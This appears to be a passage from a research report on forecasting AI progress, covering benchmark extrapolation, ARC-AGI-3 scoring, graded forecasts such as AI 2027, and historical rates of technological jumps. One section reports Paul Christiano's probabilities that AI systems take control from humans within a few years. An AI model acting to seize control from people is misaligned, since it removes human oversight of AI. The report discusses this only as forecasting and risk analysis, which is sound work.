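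The researchers then fitted a single S-shaped surface to compute and hint level together, and used it to predict how a large model would score with no hints. They tested this on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, using the Delphi models. A model trained with 10^23 operations scored 25.9%, and they predicted this to within 3 points using runs of at most 10^20 operations. A standard curve fitted to the same small models predicted a score 13 points too low. Adding models trained with up to 10^22 operations only reduced the error to 12 points.

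Across five model families and three benchmarks, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. At its worst, the standard method predicted a score near 100% for a model that scored 12%. Only the Delphi models came from a single consistent recipe, which limits the evidence. The hint method also needs worked solutions, so it can't help with problems that nobody has solved. On the Delphi models, the average error was about 10 points when the researchers used only one training run at each size, compared with 3.3 when they averaged several.

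All of these forecasts assume that the developer will build the large model much as it built the small ones. Bengio and colleagues observe that gains increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training, which the loss from that training cannot reflect. To measure how much this matters, Zhang, Jin and colleagues' *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the best accuracy that models reach with a given amount of initial training compute. For most tasks this limit stayed fairly stable over time, but for mathematical reasoning it kept rising.

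### The leap on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a best score of 0.5% at the March 2026 launch, by Claude Opus 4.6. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under comparable conditions, while the ECI stayed near its trend.

The scoring makes steep rises in the score likely. The score for each completed level is the number of moves a human needs divided by the number the model needs, with the result squared. A model that needs twice as many moves as a person gets 25%, and one that needs five times as many gets 4%, at which point the testers stop the run. Later levels count for more, and a player can reach them only by finishing the earlier ones. In a five-level game, completing three levels earns at most 40%.

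A model that finishes three of the five levels with twice the human number of moves would score 10%. A successor that finishes all five with 1.2 times the human number would score 69%. The successor completes two more levels and uses 40% fewer moves per level, but its score is about seven times as high.

The logistic formula behind the ECI offers a way to remove some of this distortion. In that formula, steady gains in ability produce steady gains in the log-odds of a score, ln(score / (1 − score)). The scores of successive OpenAI models look quite different on the two scales:

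| Model | Score | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.2% | | |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 7.4 | 3.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 54.9 | 3.0 |

In points, the last gain is more than seven times the one before it. In log-odds, they are the same size.

The scoring method can explain only part of this rise. Scores rose from 0.5% to 62.7%, a gain of 5.8 in log-odds. At 14 points a year, the ECI would have risen by about 7 points in those six months. Judging by Epoch AI's conversions for FrontierMath and the mock mathematics competition, a 7-point rise usually brings a gain of about 1.2 to 1.6 in log-odds. ARC-AGI-3 scores therefore rose roughly four to five times as much in log-odds as the general trend would suggest. Squaring the efficiency could explain a factor of about two at low scores, and the sequence of levels could explain some of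 the rest.

The way models play may be another cause. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes an almost binary pattern in which a leading model generally plays about as efficiently as people do once it has worked out a game's rules. A moderate improvement in working out rules could then turn many near-total failures into near-complete successes. ARC Prize itself considers Astra a step change in ability, but does not claim that it has general human-level intelligence.

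Test conditions also have a large effect on scores. A harness is the software that passes each game position to the model and returns the model's move. In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness, which preserves its private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widespread comparison of that score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. OpenAI had already shown how misleading such a comparison could be. In its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Sol went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games when OpenAI changed only the harness.

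### Inferring from one benchmark

A leap like this is good evidence that models can now do the kind of task tested, and a forecaster should revise any prediction that assumed they couldn't. It is much weaker evidence of a similar leap in general ability, because people follow dozens of benchmarks and talk most about the one that has just moved. If each of 40 benchmarks independently had a 5% chance of leaping in a given half-year, there would be an 87% chance of at least one leap.

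A forecaster also can't convert the leap into years of prior trend, the measure used to define a large advance. ARC-AGI-3 was too new to have a trend, and its first scores were almost flat. At the pace of improvement between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the gain from Sol to Astra would have taken about 275 more releases, an absurd figure that results from scores starting near zero.

For the same reason, a near-zero score is poor evidence that success is far away. Hints, partial marks or repeated attempts can show whether models are making progress that the official score misses. At launch, ARC Prize Foundation had such a sign from one game, on which Opus 4.6 scored 0% unaided and 97.1% with a harness that researchers had built by hand. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

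The jump is stronger evidence of a general advance if it remains when scores are converted to log-odds, if the harness has not changed, and if unrelated benchmarks also rise faster than usual. The ARC-AGI-3 result meets the first two conditions, but the ECI shows little sign of the third. In May 2026, the outside leaderboards that Epoch AI used for the index included ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 but not ARC-AGI-3. Since the index can hide uneven skills, a forecaster who cares about learning in unfamiliar settings should test Astra and its predecessors on other tasks that require it.

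## How accurate have past forecasts of AI progress been?

Forecasts published in advance are a harder test than backtests, because an analyst who runs a backtest already knows roughly how things turned out. The record of these published forecasts is mixed. For 2025, forecasters overestimated benchmark scores and underestimated AI companies' revenue. In 2026, AI research seems to have sped up more than several prominent forecasters expected. Predictions of when AI will take over AI research have shifted by years within months, and nobody can score them until the event happens or the predicted dates pass.

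### Predictions and outcomes

Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has an unusually long public record of AI forecasts. In 2021 he wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a blog post about the next five years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* judges that he got nearly everything right, with errors in both directions. AI beat people at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, about three years before he expected, while the rise in AI propaganda he predicted did not happen.

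His group, the AI Futures Project, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, a fictional company automates all its programming and then builds superintelligence, AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, during 2027. The scenario contains many checkable figures and dates. The group's own *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) checks those for 2025 and compares some of them with a survey in which other forecasters had made predictions for the same year.

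In the table below, "too fast" means the forecaster expected more progress than had happened by the stated date. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real programming problems.

| Made | Forecaster | Prediction | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Kokotajlo | AI beats people at Diplomacy in 2025 | Late 2022 | Too slow |
| 2021 | Kokotajlo | AI propaganda rises | It did not | Too fast |
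| 2024 | Elon Musk | AI is probably smarter than any single human in 2025 | Mostly false | Too fast |
| 2024–25 | Survey | 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025 | 81% | Too fast |
| 2024–25 | Survey | Combined revenue of the leading AI companies in 2025 | About twice the forecast | Too slow |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* | 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Too fast |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* | Leading company worth $500 billion in June 2025 | October 2025 | Too fast |
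| April 2025 | *AI 2027* | Leading company's revenue reaches $18 billion a year in 2025 | About $20 billion | Slightly too slow |
| 2025–26 | Ryan Greenblatt | AI research speeds up 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026 | About 1.9 times at Anthropic, on METR's estimate | Too slow, if METR is right |

Musk's prediction comes from *2025 in AI predictions*, which also grades two other bold forecasts as false. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous math problems, during 2025. Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that by the end of that year his company would have an algorithm that could prove theorems as well as he could.

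The last row of the table is the least certain. thezvi reports the forecast by Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, and adds that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. But METR's estimate of the acceleration is rough. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3, and it guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the figure is 1.3, AI sped up progress by a factor of 1 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 1.24, which is inside Greenblatt's range, but if it is 1.9, the factor is about 1.7, well outside that range.

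Forecasters also had some warning. About six weeks before METR published its report, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. thezvi argues that anyone who greatly revised their forecast in November should have made much of that change earlier.

### Grading *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project graded its scenario by comparing how fast each quantity moved with the predicted pace. For example, the scenario had the leading company's valuation, shown in the table, rising from $300 billion in April 2025 to $500 billion in June. OpenAI didn't reach $500 billion until October, taking about six months instead of two, so by this simple calculation its valuation grew at about a third of the predicted pace.

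Across all the quantitative predictions, the group put progress at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. That figure depends on how the grader weights the predictions. Seven of the 15 were about compute, which was mostly on pace, so the group averaged within categories before combining them and got results between 58% and 66%. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives 75%, and their median is 84%. There is a good case for the lower figures, because companies buy compute to make progress, and the amount they buy doesn't measure what their models can do.

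The scenario's largest error about AI ability was on SWE-bench Verified. It predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% within a few months, but the score rose by only 2.5 points.

The accuracy of the time-horizon forecast depends on which version is judged. The group's April 2025 model was accurate, since the 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from that model. But the graph that the group originally published contained an error. The horizon grew at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on that graph, so readers who relied on it got a forecast that was much too fast.

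The scenario also predicted uplift, which is how much AI speeds up research on AI software. This prediction scored very badly. In a discussion at Second Thoughts, a member of the grading team explained that this was more because the group had lowered its estimate of uplift in early 2025 than because uplift had grown slowly since then. No agreed measurement of uplift existed in early 2025 or at the time of grading, so the group was comparing one estimate with another.

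Most of the scenario's descriptions of 2025 were accurate. It predicted assistants that could order food or fill in spreadsheets but would struggle to find many users, and programming agents that would become much more useful. It was wrong about the leading company's advantage over its rivals, which it put at three to nine months. The group now thinks the real lead was two months at most.

The group then used its grade to revise the scenario's dates. *AI 2027* has AI take over programming 21 months after publication and reach superintelligence after 33. At 65% of that pace, the two events would come after about 32 and 51 months, in late 2027 and mid-2029. Because the group also expected compute and the number of researchers to grow more slowly, it settled on mid-2028 and mid-2030.

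Nine months later, the same group reached almost the opposite conclusion. After METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario. The earlier grade averages many quantities from 2025, including valuations and benchmark scores, while the later one uses only AI's contribution to the pace of research in 2026. Both can be correct, but adjusting every date by the 65% figure would have moved the dates in the wrong direction for AI's contribution to research, the quantity that matters most to the scenario.

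### Are forecasters always too slow?

Forecasters have both underestimated and overestimated AI progress, although people who follow AI often claim that they always underestimate it. In two well-known cases, the trend lines that Ho and colleagues and METR extended from 2024 and early 2025 were too low. But forecasters then overestimated benchmark progress in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* argues that forecasters as a whole should not change their views much because of that year's results, and one year of moderate errors is weak evidence of a lasting bias.

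Forecasts of real-world effects have also been wrong in both directions. AI revenue grew faster than the survey respondents expected, even though that year's models scored lower on SWE-bench Verified than they had predicted. Customers apparently paid for AI before it reached the benchmark scores that forecasters expected. Naam finds, based on data from Google and OpenAI, that forecasters overestimated the length of tasks that AI can complete in practice.

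Forecasts of when human-level AI or broad automation will arrive are harder to judge, because the ones that have already failed are a biased sample. A prediction that AI would match humans by 2025 is now wrong, but a prediction of 2047 can't be shown to be too early for another two decades. Anyone who counts only settled forecasts of this kind will therefore find only dates that were too early. Lists of milestones that AI has already reached have the opposite bias, since they leave out abilities that people expected by now but that AI still lacks.

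Accurate benchmark forecasts don't settle when human-level AI will arrive. Two people can agree on next year's scores and still disagree greatly about the date if one of them thinks benchmarks reveal little about real work. Epoch AI describes this disagreement over benchmarks as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Mechanize, a startup. Epoch AI did find that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher scores on FrontierMath than those who expected it later.

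The same problem affects forecasts that will come due at the end of 2026. A central path from the *AI 2027* model gives an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks by then, while a path at the scenario's speed in the group's newer model gives about a year. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts a 50% horizon of years to decades for software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, but a 90% horizon of only hours or days for the same kind of task. Several of these figures could be right even though they are far apart, because they refer to different tasks and success rates. METR's January 2026 task suite could not have tested most of them, since its measurements are unreliable above 16 hours.

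### How the dates moved

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explains that when the group began writing *AI 2027*, the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median for superintelligence, the date by which he thought it was as likely as not to have arrived. By publication, his median was already a year later, so the scenario's dates should not be read as a plain statement of when the group expected superintelligence.

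The group's forecast has kept changing since. The table covers three milestones because the group changed which one it reported. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. A superhuman AI researcher is AI that such a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers working without AI. This milestone amounts to full automation of AI research.

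| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | AGI | 2027 |
| February 2025 | AGI | 2028 |
| August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released with the December 2025 forecast, put the full automation of programming about three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. Much of the delay came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the programming. By April 2026, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder more than a year earlier, and Lifland's by a similar amount.

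In August, the group made its model less dependent on time horizons. It had come to doubt that any particular horizon would mark the arrival of an automated coder, so it added two other ways of estimating the date, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on how much AI speeds up their programmers. The second method subtracts one from the speed-up and extrapolates the growth of the remainder. For example, if AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast, the remainder is 0.5. Doubling it once makes them 2 times as fast, and doubling it again makes them 3 times as fast. With these additions, the group moved its dates only slightly earlier and felt "somewhat more confident" (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

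The largest revision came less than three months later. Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027, according to thezvi, and everyone on the team now thinks 2027 is the likely year unless companies deliberately slow down. The group now expects the harder milestone earlier than it expected the easier one in April. The new evidence also contradicted the assumption behind the later dates the group gave in December, because METR's report concerned the kind of speed-up that comes before full automation.

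### What the revisions reveal about error bounds

New evidence should change a forecast, so a large revision doesn't prove that the earlier forecast was careless. But a forecaster who expects to revise in a particular direction should already have done so. Kokotajlo's dates moved later twice and then earlier twice, so they don't show a simple bias towards early or late dates. Frequent large revisions do, however, imply that the original range should have been wide.

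The reason is a basic rule of probability that the variance of a forecast today (the square of its standard deviation) should equal the variance the forecaster expects to remain after seeing new evidence, plus the variance of the revision. Kokotajlo made four revisions of roughly one to two years each between January 2025 and November 2026. If he should have expected revisions of that size, his standard deviation at the start should have been at least √(4 × 1²) to √(4 × 2²), or two to four years. For a bell-shaped forecast centred on 2027, that puts the upper end of a 90% range between 2030 and 2034. The range should have been wider still, because uncertainty remains today. This estimate is crude, since it rests on four revisions and the milestones changed over that period.

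Kokotajlo's date ranges seem to have been wide enough to include the new estimate. In August 2026 he gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029, so an arrival in 2027 would fall in the earlier half of his range. But thezvi reports that he had given only about a 4% chance to an acceleration like the one METR found.

One such surprise is a reason to suspect the model, but it can't show that his probabilities were wrong, because a forecaster who makes 25 independent predictions at 4% should expect one of them to come true. Suppose he had been 90% sure of a model that gave the acceleration a 4% chance, and had put the other 10% on an unknown alternative that gave it a 50% chance. His overall forecast would then have been 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 8.6%, more than twice the model's 4%. Once the acceleration happened, he should have put about 58% on the alternative.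 Allowing for a mistaken model has little effect on the central estimate, but it can double the probability of an extreme outcome.

An accurate forecast is close to the outcome, while a calibrated forecaster's 90% ranges contain the outcome nine times out of ten, however wide they are. Most entries in the table of predictions are single figures, so we can check their accuracy but not the forecasters' calibration. McLau gave a 60% chance to a prediction that failed, which is almost no evidence about his calibration, because a calibrated forecaster is wrong on 40% of such predictions.

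Even when forecasters publish ranges, a few questions are a weak test of how reliable those ranges are. On ten independent questions, a forecaster whose 90% ranges contain the outcome 90% of the time in the long run has about a 74% chance of getting at least nine right. A forecaster whose 90% ranges contain the outcome only 70% of the time still has about a 15% chance of doing so. Ten questions about AI in a single year provide less evidence than this, because one new model can raise the scores on several benchmarks together.

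More data does not always make a forecast more certain. When asked whether a year of results from 2026 would reduce its uncertainty about when an automated coder will arrive, the AI Futures Project replied that it should on average, but that the uncertainty could easily grow. If the date seemed further off, the remaining probability would spread over more years, partly because the group expects growth in compute and in the number of researchers to slow down. Forecasters will therefore tend to sound more certain after moving their dates earlier than after moving them later, even if both changes are sensible responses to the evidence.

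### Christiano's forecast and its critics

Another forecast from November 2026, by Paul Christiano, attracted even more attention. Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, helped invent the method of training chatbots on human feedback, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he was speaking for himself. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), a podcast interview, he gave about a one-in-three chance that companies would build superintelligence within a year if they did not slow down. He put the risk of AI systems taking control from humans over the same period closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed.

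In lectures that month, Christiano called the risk of a takeover within three years high, and likened it to a coin flip if developers built AI in the fastest and easiest way (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He said that no quantitative model or set of comparable past cases could supply the number, so any figure was subjective. Readers therefore have to judge a forecast like this by the arguments behind it and the forecaster's record.

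Others who expect rapid progress give lower probabilities. thezvi thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is slightly less likely than not, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in that year as the default. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls the idea that AI could overthrow a government within six months an outlier, even among people who fear such an event. Most of them think the extreme risks are more likely a few years away. Anthropic's redactions also prevent outsiders from judging how well METR's report supports the new dates.

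Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagrees more strongly. He doubts that AI systems working with a fixed supply of chips could keep improving AI software long enough to produce an enormous gain. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he gave such a gain a 10–20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040.

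The next year may do little to settle the dispute between Erdil and Christiano. Spread evenly over three years, Erdil's estimate comes to about 5% a year, compared with Christiano's 33%. The events they describe differ slightly but are similar enough to compare. Superintelligence arriving within the year would be about seven times as likely on Christiano's figure as on Erdil's. A year without it would be only about 1.4 times as likely on Erdil's figure as on Christiano's (95% against 67%), so it would favour Erdil only slightly. If the companies did slow down, Christiano's forecast would not apply.

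More modest predictions can be checked sooner. Erdil expects full automation much later than Kokotajlo does, but he predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. If AI can't do these things by then, even the more cautious forecaster will have overestimated the pace of progress.

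## How often do technologies jump ahead of their trend?

The history of technology gives a rough base rate for breakthroughs. Jumps equal to a century of earlier progress happened about once per thousand years of a trend, even among trends that researchers picked because they looked abrupt. Smaller advances are far more common, but no historical sample uses the threshold for a large advance in AI, which is getting one year ahead of the trend within about three months.

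### Ninety suggestions, 38 trends

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) is the most thorough search for technologies that jumped ahead of their trend. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, was one of its main authors. To find candidates, the researchers asked on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty for good examples, and searched Google Images for graphs with sudden rises. They gathered about ninety suggestions but left out many for which they found no historical records. The final set has 21 case studies, ranging from ship size to the treatment of syphilis.

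AI Impacts had to choose what to measure in each case. For the cotton gin, which separates cotton fibre from seeds, it could have used the amount of cotton cleaned per worker per day, the cost of cleaning it or the number of injuries. It favoured measures that had usable data and seemed likely to contain a jump, and ended up with 38 trends.

AI Impacts converted each gain into years of progress at the past rate, which it calculated as the average rate between an earlier data point and the last point before the gain. It tested a point only if at least two others came before it. It then subtracted the time that had passed, so a century's worth of progress all at once after a century of stagnation does not count as a jump. A researcher then judged whether each jump clearly broke an established trend or might only reflect noisy or sparse data.

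| Type of jump | Number of jumps | Trends with at least one (of 38) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years or more | 88 | 20 |
| A hundred years or more | 39 | 15 |
| Ten years or more, clear break | 20 | 16 |
| A hundred years or more, clear break | 14 | 12 |

Some events moved several trends at once, so 63 events account for all 88 jumps. Only ten events produced a jump that was both worth a century of progress and a clear break from the trend. They were the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun of the First World War, nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental missile and a high-temperature superconductor.

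### A clear jump and a doubtful one

A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. The first one, discovered in 1911, worked below 4.2 kelvin, or about 4 degrees above absolute zero. Later discoveries raised the record temperature by an average of 0.41 kelvin a year. In 1986 it stood at around 30 kelvin, roughly the highest that accepted theory seemed to allow. A year later, researchers found a compound that worked at over 90 kelvin.

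The gain of about 60 kelvin would have taken about 146 years at the earlier rate of 0.41 kelvin a year. Subtracting the one year that passed puts the jump 145 years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts reports 140 years, and the small difference comes from the rounded temperatures used here. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), which summarizes the project, counts this as a clear break. The record never returned to its old trend, and after the jump it rose by an average of 5.7 kelvin a year, fourteen times the earlier rate.

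The Meidum Pyramid in Egypt is a doubtful case. Over seven thousand years, the tallest structures had grown from 5 metres to 13. The Pyramid of Djoser then reached 62.5 metres, and four more record-breaking pyramids followed within about a century, the tallest of them 146.5 metres high. Meidum was the second of the five. By the standard calculation it was more than a thousand years ahead of the trend, but Grace did not count it as a clear break because, after Djoser, it was no longer clear which trend a forecaster should have expected to continue.

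Even some of the ten clear cases depend on judgement. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts had no long record of the world's largest ships, so it used the Royal Navy's biggest warships instead. If ship size was growing exponentially, the *Great Eastern* was about 400 years early. But the warships fit a hyperbola better, and on that curve it was only 11 to 13 years early. Grace would not be surprised if further checking changed one or two of the ten entries, but would be surprised if the list gained or lost more than three.

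### Where jumps tend to happen

Some of these jumps were predictable. The first aircraft to cross the Atlantic nonstop, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best passenger liner. Aircraft had been getting faster for sixteen years, but they didn't appear in the record of crossing speeds until they had the range to make the crossing. If a plane as slow as the Wright brothers' 1903 machine could have flown that far, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend in ship speeds.

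The intercontinental missile followed the same pattern. An unpowered projectile has to travel at roughly 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, so the first missile to do so was bound to break the speed record by a wide margin. Grace points out that someone watching rockets improve could have forecast the jump. Forecasters should therefore look for methods that are improving quickly but still fall short of a minimum requirement.

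Jumps were also more common in trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship or the height of a building. These 16 trends averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. The six trends that tracked how well a product did its main job averaged 0.3, and none had a jump of a hundred years. This fits the view in AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* that jumps of more than about ten years are rare on measures that people naturally care about. If AI follows the same pattern, scores on narrow benchmarks should jump more often than a broad index of ability.

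Progress also tended to be faster after a jump. Grace found that the rate of progress changed sharply at some point in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a forecaster who has just seen a jump should consider faster progress more likely to follow than a return to the old rate.

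### Why the counts are too high

AI Impacts searched for jumps, so its sample contains more of them than a random selection of trends would. Of its 38 trends, 12 (32%) had a clear jump of at least a hundred years. Suppose only 3% of all technological trends have ever had such a jump, but the researchers were 15 times as likely to notice those trends as the others. The sample would then contain 0.03 × 15 = 0.45 trends with a jump for every 0.97 without, so 32% of the trends in it would still have one.

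Nobody knows how strong this selection was, so the true share can't be calculated. AI Impacts therefore treats its figures as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. A few trends cover only a short period and may have had jumps at other times, which would bias the figures downward. Selection is probably the larger problem, since it affected the choice of both technologies and measures.

The counts are also hard to apply to AI because a jump of a given number of years is a much larger improvement in a fast field than in a slow one. If something improves by 1% a year, a ten-year jump is a gain of about 10%, and a hundred-year jump is a factor of 2.7. If it doubles every year, a ten-year jump is a sudden 1,024-fold improvement. Ten-year jumps should therefore be much rarer in a field as fast as AI, where a one-year jump can be a big improvement and still be too small for AI Impacts to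 have recorded it.

### From a share to a yearly rate

The share of technologies that have ever jumped depends on how long people have kept records. The next table shows the chance of at least one jump for three constant yearly rates.

| Chance per year | Over 10 years | Over 100 years | Over 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |

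If 63% of technologies have jumped ahead of their trend at some point, the yearly chance of a jump could be 1% or 0.1%, depending on the length of the record. Reading the 32% from AI Impacts as the chance of a jump next year overestimates that chance several hundredfold.

AI Impacts found that trends averaged one clear hundred-year jump per thousand years. Among trends with at least one such jump, the average was two per thousand years. These averages give every trend equal weight, however long its record. When AI Impacts pooled the years from all the trends, the rate was about 0.2 jumps per thousand years, because a few trends include thousands of early years with poor data.

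The two methods can give very different results. If one trend has a single jump in 100 years and another has none in 10,000, averaging their separate rates gives 0.5% a year, while dividing one jump by the combined 10,100 years gives about 0.01%. Neither method is right for every purpose, but modern technologies change faster than ancient ones, so the long periods without a jump are probably weak evidence about the next few years of AI.

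Although jumps are rare in any given year, clear jumps of at least a hundred years' progress made up, on average, 14% of all the progress in a trend. A trend line fitted to a period without such a jump will therefore tend to underestimate long-run progress.

### Sempere's attempt at a prior

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from Wikipedia's articles on the history of technology, which weren't compiled with jumps in mind. He read about each one and judged whether its progress had ever been abrupt. He decided that 19 had a jump, 13 might have had one and 18 probably didn't. Twelve of the 50 technologies (24%) had jumps that he rated as big, including aviation, printing, radar and aluminium production.

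His standard was looser than AI Impacts' because he used his own judgement instead of measured trends. To allow for this, he assumed that about a third of his big jumps would pass a stricter test. That left 4 of the 50 technologies, or 8%, which he rounded to 10%.

He then estimated that the first big jump came an average of 88 years after 1750, or after the technology began if that was later, and converted this to a chance of about 1% a year. He left out printing because its jump came in the fifteenth century. Since only about 10% of technologies would ever jump, the chance for a technology chosen at random was 10% of 1%, or 0.1% a year.

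The 88-year average includes only technologies that jumped, so the 1% cannot apply to technologies in general. The 11 waits in Sempere's list add up to 969 years. If the 38 technologies without a big jump have each gone 150 years without one, they add 5,700 years. Dividing 11 jumps by 6,669 years gives about 0.16% a year. Keeping only a third of the jumps, as Sempere did, reduces this to about 0.05%, half of his own figure.

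A member of the AI Impacts team objected that even the 8% might be too high, because many of the entries on Sempere's list are whole fields. Robotics, for example, contains many separate technologies, and a jump in any one of them would make the whole field count. The chance for any single technology would then be much lower. But the team member accepted that AI might be better compared with a whole field.

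Sempere checked this by dividing his list into broad and narrow entries. Big jumps occurred in 5 of the 21 broad entries and 7 of the 29 narrow ones, or 24% of each. Medium-sized jumps were more common in the broad entries, as the objection would suggest. The samples are too small to settle the question.

The two projects examined eight of the same technologies. Sempere marked seven of them as plausibly having big jumps, and AI Impacts found clear hundred-year jumps in three. This roughly supports his decision to keep only a third, although seven cases are too few to distinguish a third from a half.

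The evidence supports only an order-of-magnitude estimate that a typical modern technology makes a jump of the size AI Impacts called large perhaps once in one or two thousand years. Sempere's similar result is weaker confirmation of AI Impacts' rate than it looks, because he based his one-third discount on their 32%. For AI, he raised his estimate to a 30% chance that it ever jumps and, if it does, a 2% chance each year, or 0.6% a year overall, but said he had no principled method for this. He also noted that the figures might apply only while humans do the research.

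### Advances in electronic components

In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) counted smaller advances in a much larger and more recent sample. They used 1.74 million product records from two distributors of electronic parts to track 204 capabilities, each a single number for one type of component, such as the clock speed of memory chips. They chose most of these by applying fixed rules about the amount of data and the total change over time, then reviewing the results manually. The rules exclude capabilities that barely changed, so the sample still leans towards technologies that made progress.

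For each capability, they found the value that only the best 1% of each year's products exceeded, and defined the frontier as the highest such value so far. They counted an advance when the frontier rose by more than about 26% since the last year with enough data. This happened in 270 of 2,449 yearly observations, or 11%.

This 11% is about a hundred times the rate of clear jumps in the AI Impacts sample, mainly because the two studies count different things. An advance of 26% can be on trend, so a capability that improves by a steady 30% every year would count as advancing every year without ever jumping ahead. METR's time horizons double every 89 to 196 days, which means they grow by 26% every one to two months. A forecaster therefore can't use the 11% as the yearly chance of a large advance in AI.

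M'Hamdi and Jeong also examined whether progress comes in bursts, using 29 hand-selected capabilities. They counted advances in consecutive years as one episode, and 78% of the episodes lasted a single year. On average, the year of an advance accounted for 79% of the total gain over that year and the next two.

Chance could produce much the same pattern of sudden leaps and long pauses that both results seem to show. If advances happened at random in 11% of years, about 89% of episodes would last a single year. The three-year windows also start with a large gain by design, so the first year will usually have the largest share. M'Hamdi and Jeong acknowledge that they would need to compare their data with models of smooth progress before claiming that a special mechanism causes the bursts.

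### Could anyone have predicted the next advance?

M'Hamdi and Jeong tested whether a statistical model could predict which components would advance in the coming year. Their simpler model used only four facts about a capability's history, including its recent improvement and the time since its last advance. For each of 19 test years, from 2005 to 2023, they fitted the model only to data from earlier years and then scored its predictions.

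History turned out to be a weak guide. The model's Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for an advance, 0 for none), was 0.0980. Lower scores are better. Predicting the average frequency of 10.95% every time would have scored 0.1095 × 0.8905, or about 0.0975. The comparison is slightly unfair to the model, because knowing the average would have required hindsight, but it leaves little sign that the model's yearly probabilities were useful.

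The second model had 20 more indicators, including competition between manufacturers, the number of new products and recent advances in related components, but it did worse than the first. M'Hamdi and Jeong compared the models by how often each gave a higher probability to a component that advanced than to one that didn't, a measure on which guessing scores 50%. The extra indicators lowered the score in 15 of the 19 years, and by 4.2 percentage points on average (95% interval 1.5 to 7.4).

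The larger model was also overconfident. In the 40 cases where it gave a probability between 30% and 40%, only 10% of the components advanced. Its Brier score rose to 0.1048.

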